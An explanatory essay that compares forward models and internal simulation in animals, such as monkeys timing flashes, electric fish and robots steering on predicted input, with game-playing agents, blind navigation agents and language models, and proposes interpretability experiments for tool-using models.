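A monkey keeps its eyes on a central spot while three flashes appear at equal intervals. It must then move its eyes to a target when a fourth flash would be due. The interval varies from 600 to 1,000 milliseconds across trials, and the monkey earns a larger reward the more accurate its timing is. It doesn't move its eyes between flashes, so the researchers could look for prediction without the muscle commands and sensations of an ongoing movement.

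The design builds on an older theory of timing, summarised in *A neural circuit model for human sensorimotor timing*. In this theory, the brain adds up the ticks of an internal clock and acts when the total reaches a fixed threshold, so it acts sooner if the clock runs faster. In earlier experiments on monkeys, Jazayeri's group had found that activity in the frontal cortex before a delayed movement went through much the same sequence whatever the delay, but faster when the delay was short. The speed of this activity, like the clock's, therefore seemed to control when the movement began.

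In the new task, the brain might simply measure the two intervals between flashes, then set the speed after the third flash. Or it might set a speed after the second flash, use it to predict the third, and correct it if the prediction is wrong. Suppose activity rises from 0 to a threshold of 100, and the monkey initially expects an interval of 800 milliseconds. If the second flash comes after 600, the activity has reached only 75. The shortfall indicates that the speed was too low. If the monkey now expects 680 milliseconds, the activity will reach 88 by the time the third flash arrives, and the smaller shortfall allows another correction. (The numbers are invented, and most real neurons follow more complicated patterns than a steady rise.)

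The two accounts differ in what should happen between the second and third flashes. In a study published in 2019, Seth Egger, Jazayeri and two colleagues recorded neural activity in a region of the frontal cortex in two monkeys. Between the first two flashes, the speed of the activity didn't depend on the interval, which the monkey couldn't yet know. Between the second and third, the activity ran more slowly when the interval was longer, as it did before the eye movement. MIT News' *Controlling our internal world* describes this later activity as a covert plan that resembles the controller's activity but isn't tied to a response.

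The neural activity also matched the monkeys' estimates more closely than it matched the true intervals. The monkeys tended to respond too late after short intervals and too early after long ones, as if they were combining what they had just seen with the average interval in the task. The speed of the neural activity showed the same bias, which was smaller after the third flash, when the monkeys had more information. Measuring only the time since the last flash would not produce this pattern.

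Reza Shadmehr, a neuroscientist who didn't take part in the study, told MIT News that the work shows where in the brain this simulation takes place. The researchers claimed only that they had found activity with the expected properties. They did not know whether the frontal region computed the prediction itself. The speed signal might come from the thalamus, which might receive it from the cerebellum. What looked like a steady control signal might also be the lasting effect of different starting states.

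It is also unclear whether the activity between flashes simulates a movement or is a general expectation of the next flash that the brain later uses to time a movement. The researchers recorded the activity but did not alter it, so they could not show that changing the prediction of the third flash changes when the eyes move. Their earlier work had shown that silencing the region disrupts timing, but that doesn't identify what this particular activity does. *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* reports that several later experiments support the general idea that an input can control timing by setting the speed of neural activity.

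### Grush's emulation theory

The brain could in principle give a forward model a command that it never sends to the muscles, and the model would still predict the result. In 2004 the philosopher Rick Grush made this the basis of a general theory of imagery, perception and thought. He called the forward model an *emulator*. During a real movement, the emulator runs alongside the body, and feedback from the senses corrects it. During imagery, according to Grush, the brain blocks the command to the muscles and runs the emulator offline, producing mock sensations of a movement that isn't happening.

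When a person imagines a reach, the emulator predicts how the movement would feel and where the hand would end up. A prepared command specifies only what the muscles should do, so the emulator explains more about imagining a reach than preparation alone does. Wolpert and colleagues mention a similar use in mental practice, where a person could compare possible actions by predicting their results without performing them.

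Even if forward models guide movement, the same circuits may not produce imagery. People also remember what their movements look and feel like, and they could use those memories to imagine a movement. Zenon Pylyshyn argued more generally that people who imagine an event may draw on what they know about how such events unfold. On that view, an imagined reach could take a realistic amount of time, and even activate some of the same brain areas as a real one, without an emulator running. Grush's theory makes it harder to test whether people are using an emulator or remembering, because it allows an emulator to be a large memory of past commands and their results, which the brain searches for the closest match.

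Imagery also lacks the sensory correction that keeps a forward model accurate. In the analysis by Wolpert and colleagues, predictions from motor commands alone become steadily more biased and less certain. An emulator might therefore be accurate enough for a short imagined reach but drift over a long sequence of movements, unless something else corrected it.

The experiments on fish, reaching and timing support parts of the theory, but they don't test this central claim. The fish's negative image lasts only a fraction of a second after each command. Wolpert's participants moved their hands. The monkeys' activity occurred without movement, but it stayed in step with real flashes, which corrected it. A better test would alter a forward model that guides a real movement, for example by training people with a misleading force, and check whether their imagined movements acquire the same error.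 Even then, researchers would have to rule out that people had learned what to expect and were just imagining that.

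## Whether the comparison with animals holds for networks without bodies

An animal's forward model takes a copy of a motor command and predicts the sensation that should follow. Networks that play games or write text have no muscles or nerves, so parts of this scheme may have no counterpart in them.

| Part of the scheme in animals | Network that plays a game | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Motor command | The move | The next word |
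| Efference copy | Not needed if the next board shows the move | The same word, added to the input |
| Predicted sensation | In the Sokoban agent, coming pushes marked on the board | Probabilities for the next word |
| Correction by the real sensation | The next board can change the marked routes | Later words change the activations |
| Delayed feedback | None, because the game waits | None, because the text waits |
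| Separate predicting circuit | In the Sokoban agent, path channels and the weights between them | None found in the studies of rhyming |

The clearest difference from animals is delay. A person reaching for a cup has to estimate the present from late signals, but Leela doesn't, because the board stays the same while it computes a move. There are other reasons to predict, though. The Sokoban agent can't undo a push, and any agent may have to act while part of the scene is out of sight.

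Animals correct their predictions at two speeds. A new sensation changes the estimate of the hand's position at once, while the connections in the electric fish change over minutes and improve later predictions. Language models also have a fast and a slow correction, but the slow one happens only during training, when errors in predicting the next word change the weights. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and a new word changes only the activations.

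Engineers have built the whole scheme into some agents, such as Dreamer, whose simulator predicts the next latent state from the latest action and corrects it using the next observation. But brains, unlike most networks, are also spontaneously active. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from 109 neurons of a tiny worm that researchers held still. The neurons' activity still passed through states that correspond to seven kinds of movement, such as going forward and turning. A transformer computes nothing between inputs, so researchers can't look for this kind of spontaneous rehearsal in it.

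### An output word that returns as input

The word a language model has just produced becomes part of its next input, so it is the most obvious candidate for an efference copy. Suppose a model reads "The children ran to the" and gives "beach" a probability of 0.5, "park" 0.3 and "door" 0.2. A program outside the network picks a word at random according to these probabilities, in this case "park", and adds it to the text. The network then processes "The children ran to the park".

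In the fish, subtracting the predicted disturbance leaves whatever the outside world added, such as the signal from a worm. The same subtraction for the returned word gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for "park", −0.5 for "beach" and −0.2 for "door". These numbers reflect only the program's random draw and contain no information about the outside world. If the program always chose the most probable word, anyone with the network and the earlier text could calculate that word in advance, so the word would add no information.

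The returned word also has no mark of its origin. A transformer computes its activations from the text alone, so "park" produces the same activations whether the model wrote it or a person typed it after the same words. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't distinguish their own actions from outside influences. Chat systems mark whose turn it is, but these markers are only text, and a person can write words into the model's turn.

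The network also keeps the activations from which it computed the probabilities. Later positions can access them through attention, so the network could compare the expected "beach" with the actual "park". To test this, a researcher could keep the text fixed and change the activations at "the" so that the network expects "park". Any mismatch signal in the activations at "park" should then disappear. But an unexpected word written by a person would produce the same signal, so the signal would be evidence that the network compares text with its expectations, as a reader might, not that it keeps a record of its own commands.

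Someone else's reply is a better counterpart of a sensation than the model's own words are. If the model writes "What time is it?", the answer is a consequence of those words, not a copy of them. A forward model of conversation would predict the answer before it arrives. Training on written dialogues rewards such predictions, but it does not identify either speaker as the network.

### What acting might add

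In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues describe generative AI systems as passive. They argue that living things differ because their internal models must capture and control the sensory consequences of action. An animal keeps testing its model by intervening on the world, and they consider this essential to genuine understanding.

Pezzulo and colleagues (2026) define passive training as training on data that other people have selected, rather than data the learner has gathered by acting. They also note that people handle breakable things before they learn the word "fragile", whereas engineers often train a language model first and then build a robot's controller on top of it. On this view, passively trained networks should be weakest at predicting the effects of their own actions. However, Pezzulo and colleagues allow that active and passive learning may lead to similar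 representations of some domains, such as space, and say it is unclear whether passive training will reach a fundamental limit. These concessions are reasonable, but they make the position harder to refute, because finding an accurate map of space in a passively trained network no longer counts against it.

Kulveit and colleagues think the difference between animals and language models is mostly one of degree. Language models already affect the world, for example when people carry out plans the models wrote, but the models mostly don't perceive the results. Kulveit and colleagues expect prediction alone to produce complex representations of the world if the network has enough capacity. They compare the training text to overheard conversations that switch at random between years, settings and speakers, and think this lack of a fixed viewpoint helps explain why language models state falsehoods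 as fact. They also predict that faster feedback would make the models more aware of themselves and more inclined to change the world to match their predictions.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took a third position in 1991. *Internal simulation of perception* (Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow, 2005) quotes one of his central tenets, that "the world is its own best model". A robot with working sensors can look at the world again instead of storing a description of it. If Brooks is right, internal models should appear mainly where an agent can't consult the world. The same reasoning applies to language models, which have no bodies but can look back at earlier text. Most models in the rhyme studies did this, taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

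### Learning about actions as a spectator

The Manhattan taxi network trained on random walks never chose a turn during training, yet it encoded where most streets lead. Passive training can therefore produce a transition model. But the networks trained on shortest paths had much poorer maps, so it matters a great deal which turns the data contain. Random walks resemble an experiment because each turn is independent of traffic and the driver's plans. An agent that chooses its own actions may get less variety. MuZero, for example, gathered its own data, and its model tended to be less accurate for actions it rarely chose. So some of the advantage that Pezzulo and colleagues attribute to acting may come from varied actions in the data, which passive training can also provide.

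The transformers in *Beliefs in feedback* also observed without acting or receiving feedback. Each learned to predict the record of two simulated agents that took each other's outputs as inputs. After training, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs about each agent's hidden state from separate parts of the residual stream, with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different history. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original predictions and those the new belief implied, although such edits did not work for every process they tried.

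As with independent processes, keeping separate beliefs takes fewer dimensions. Five agents in a ring, each passing messages to the next, can be tracked separately in 40 dimensions, whereas tracking them jointly takes 59,048. The trained network's activations varied along about as many dimensions as separate tracking would predict.

In another experiment, the researchers removed one agent's actions from the record. An ideal predictor then needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, because it could no longer track the two agents separately. In the trained transformers, it took an average of 27 dimensions instead of 16 to account for 95% of the variation in activations. This suggests a use for efference copies unrelated to delay, since a circuit that receives actions as well as sensations may have a simpler prediction to make.

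The paper also proves that *any* record of two interleaved streams can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. Finding a separate belief for each stream therefore shows that the network has a compact description of the data, but not that two agents produced it. The transformer was not one of the agents in the record, so the task never required it to separate its own effects from anyone else's. The experiment supports Kulveit and colleagues' view that prediction is enough to learn how agents interact, but it doesn't test whether a network can predict the effects of its own actions.

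### Agents that navigate without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could act but sense almost nothing. The agents moved through virtual copies of real houses in steps of 25 centimetres and turns of 10 degrees. They received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading. Their recurrent network had no built-in map, and they learned from a reward for approaching and reaching the goal.

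In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time, about as often as an agent with a depth camera (94.0%), though by longer routes. They almost never succeeded without memory, and longer memory improved their performance up to about a thousand steps. An agent trained instead in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths there but failed completely in new houses.

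To find out what the memory contained, the researchers copied an agent's final memory into a second agent and gave it the same start and goal. On a scale where 100% means always succeeding by the shortest path, the second agent scored 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. But a second agent that started with an empty memory scored about 72%, so the copied memory explains only about 13 of the 22 points. With the copied memory, the second agent did equally well on the reverse journey, from goal to start, which is hard to explain if the memory held only a list of moves. A separate network could also reconstruct the free floor space from the memory. The reconstruction overlapped with the true map by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained agent.

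The researchers did not find conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with depth cameras. Brooks's position predicts this, because an agent that can see a wall has less need to remember it. Wijmans and colleagues similarly suggest that sighted agents can find easier solutions that are unavailable to blind ones. The result supports Brooks only modestly, since a sighted agent might store its map in a form that the reconstruction network couldn't read. The results are also only indirectly relevant to language models. They show that an agent can form a map without rich senses, but these agents acted throughout training and sensed every movement they made.

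One finding looks like evidence of an efference copy. The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear probe of their memory could predict with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Ten of the memory's 3,072 neurons were enough for 96%. An agent could detect a collision by predicting that a step forward would move it 25 centimetres and noticing that it moved less. But it could also detect one without a copy of the command. A successful step changes its position by a fixed amount and a turn changes its heading, so if neither change occurs, the agent has hit something. The probe results don't show which method the agents use.

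### A robot that steers on its own predictions

Ziemke and colleagues built a system with a loop like the one in Grush's theory of imagery. A small simulated robot drove around four corridors. One module turned its sensor readings into motor commands, and another predicted the next readings from the current readings and the commands. When the researchers "blindfolded" the robot, it had to steer by the predicted readings instead of real ones.

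The researchers first trained networks to predict the next sensor readings as accurately as possible, and the blindfolded robots did badly. The sensors had a short range, so the front ones were rarely active. The networks learned to predict no change in them, and the robots often missed their turns. They then switched to a longer-range sensor and selected prediction modules only by how well the blindfolded robot drove. Some robots drove for hundreds of steps without real input, although many attempts still ended in a collision.

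None of the successful modules produced readings that looked like the real ones. In the robot the researchers examined most closely, the generated readings helped it count steps between turns. With real input, one unit in the steering module started each turn when a landmark went out of view. With generated input, this unit stayed active constantly, and two others controlled the turns.

This robot copied its commands, used them to generate an input and depended on the result, yet the generated input didn't describe what its sensors would have detected. Ziemke and colleagues ask whether it counts as a simulation of perception. If researchers found a similar loop in a language model, they would still have to compare the inputs it generated with the real consequences of the model's actions, because a system can act successfully even when its simulation is inaccurate.

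### Following a hidden ball

The robot and a sighted driver could follow almost the same path by different methods. Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022), in *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, used mistakes to tell such methods apart. Twelve people and two monkeys moved a paddle to intercept a ball that was hidden for about the last 0.9 seconds of its path. A player could keep estimating the hidden ball's position from moment to moment, or use only its visible movement to calculate where it would arrive.

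The researchers also trained several hundred small recurrent networks on the task. All had to give the ball's final height, and some also had to report its position along the way. Both kinds could learn the task. The researchers compared the average error on each of 200 ball paths. The monkeys' pattern of errors closely resembled the people's, with a score of 0.89 where 1 is a perfect match. Among the networks, accuracy at the task explained only about 1% of the variation in how closely their errors resembled people's, while how well a linear readout could locate the hidden ball explained 36%.

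This is fairly good evidence that primates track the ball, though much of the variation remains unexplained. It is weaker evidence about what networks do by themselves, because the researchers had trained some of them to track it. However, networks trained to report only the ball's position also encoded its velocity while it was hidden, which they needed to keep updating the position. In this report's terms, they applied a transition model repeatedly to estimate the hidden ball's current position, not to compare possible futures.

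Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation*, compared recordings from monkeys' frontal cortex during this task with networks that had not been trained on the task. In the networks that matched best, one part had learned visual features from videos and another had learned to predict how those features would change. These networks did not act, so their success favours Kulveit and colleagues' position, and it fits the concession that active and passive learning may converge. But the best of them had learned from first-person videos relevant to movement and handling objects, so the data contained the results of people's actions.

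In a separate test, people and networks judged whether two objects in a scene would touch. People were right 74% of the time. The networks that came closest, at 61% to 63%, predict future video images directly and were a different type from those that matched neurons.

### Grid cells and the choice of training targets

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at many places as an animal moves, places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Several groups trained networks to track position and found units with similar patterns. This seemed to show that brains and networks arrive at the same solution.

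Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) challenged this conclusion in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. Their networks almost always learned to track position but almost never developed grid-like units, unless the researchers chose training targets that would produce them. The units that did appear also lacked key properties of real grid cells. The researchers concluded that such results may depend more on the details of the set-up than on any basic truth about neural circuits.

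Other studies, even some that are more optimistic about grid cells, also find that the results depend on details of the set-up. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports triangular patterns only when training used small steps and a strict limit on the size of the updates. Faster training tended to produce four-sided patterns. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), networks from different random starting points all developed units with repeating patterns. But one change to the set-up reduced the number of grid cells in one group of neurons from 58 to 3, and another eliminated them, although place cells, which fire mainly at one location, still appeared.

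A resemblance between a unit and a neuron is therefore weak evidence of a shared solution unless it persists under reasonable changes to the training. A lack of grid-like units is also weak evidence that a network doesn't track its position, since networks without them still did. A researcher who looked only for grid cells would have missed whatever those networks used instead.

### Language models that use tools

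In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues described web search and training with rewards as minimal ways for a language model to perceive the results of its actions. They noted that what a model did after release had little effect on its later training. They expected this to change as developers trained new models on text written by earlier ones, fine-tuned models on conversations with users, or updated their weights continuously.

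Many language models now use tools. A model might edit a program and run a test, and the result, such as "2 tests failed", becomes part of the model's input. Unlike the returned word "park", this result depends on something outside the text and the network. The command and its consequence are therefore separate, and a difference between the expected and actual results contains information about the world.

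A model that gathers some of its own input is no longer entirely passive by Pezzulo and colleagues' definition. If its weights stay fixed, it retains what it learns only while the result remains in its input. Training with rewards can make what it learns permanent. The model still has no body, and no needs such as hunger, which Pezzulo and colleagues regard as the source of an animal's own goals.

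Getting feedback from tools also doesn't show that a model predicts the results. If a test is quick and harmless, the model can run it and read the answer, as Brooks would recommend. Prediction is more useful before an action that is slow, expensive or irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Researchers looking for a forward model in a language model might therefore do better to start with such actions. Sokoban is a good game for studying plans for a similar reason, since some of its pushes can't be undone.

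### Borrowing the experiments

Bell could separate a command from its usual sensation because his fish were paralysed. Researchers can do the same with a tool-using model by keeping its command fixed and changing the result. They could train a probe to read the expected result from the activations just before the real one arrives. A control would have to show that the probe isn't inferring that result from the command's wording. The researchers could then edit the expected result in the activations and leave the real one unchanged. If the model compares the two, the edit should change its next step, for example by making it repeat a test that it would otherwise have run only once.

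The fish's negative image suggests another test. Researchers could make a calculator tool return answers that are one too high for several calls, then return correct answers again. A model that had adjusted its predictions would predict another high answer, so the first correct one should register as one too low. Researchers would have to look for this prediction in the activations before the answer arrives, because afterwards the model could also detect the pattern by attending to the earlier results.

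The hidden-ball task can also be adapted for networks. Researchers can withhold feedback for several steps and check whether the encoded state keeps changing as it should, then compare the model's pattern of errors with those of networks whose methods they know. Networks have an advantage over animals here because researchers can rerun them from the same moment with a single activation changed. In the 1-2-3-Go task, researchers recorded from monkeys but did not alter the activity they thought was a prediction.

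The reasons an animal would have a forward model do not easily apply to a network without a body. Nerve delays help explain why a brain would predict the position of a hand, but they give no reason to expect a forward model in a chess network. Still, the lack of a body does not rule one out, since the taxi network encoded the effects of turns without controlling a car.

Grush's account of imagery also needs care when applied to language models. The text a model writes for itself before it acts resembles imagery in that it returns as input without affecting anything outside the model. If the model writes "deleting this file will break the program", it may have predicted the consequence or repeated a common warning. Even if the sentence leads to a better action, it could be like the blindfolded robot's readings, which guided the robot without describing what it would have sensed. To find out,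 researchers would have to change the predicted consequence and see whether the later steps change to match.
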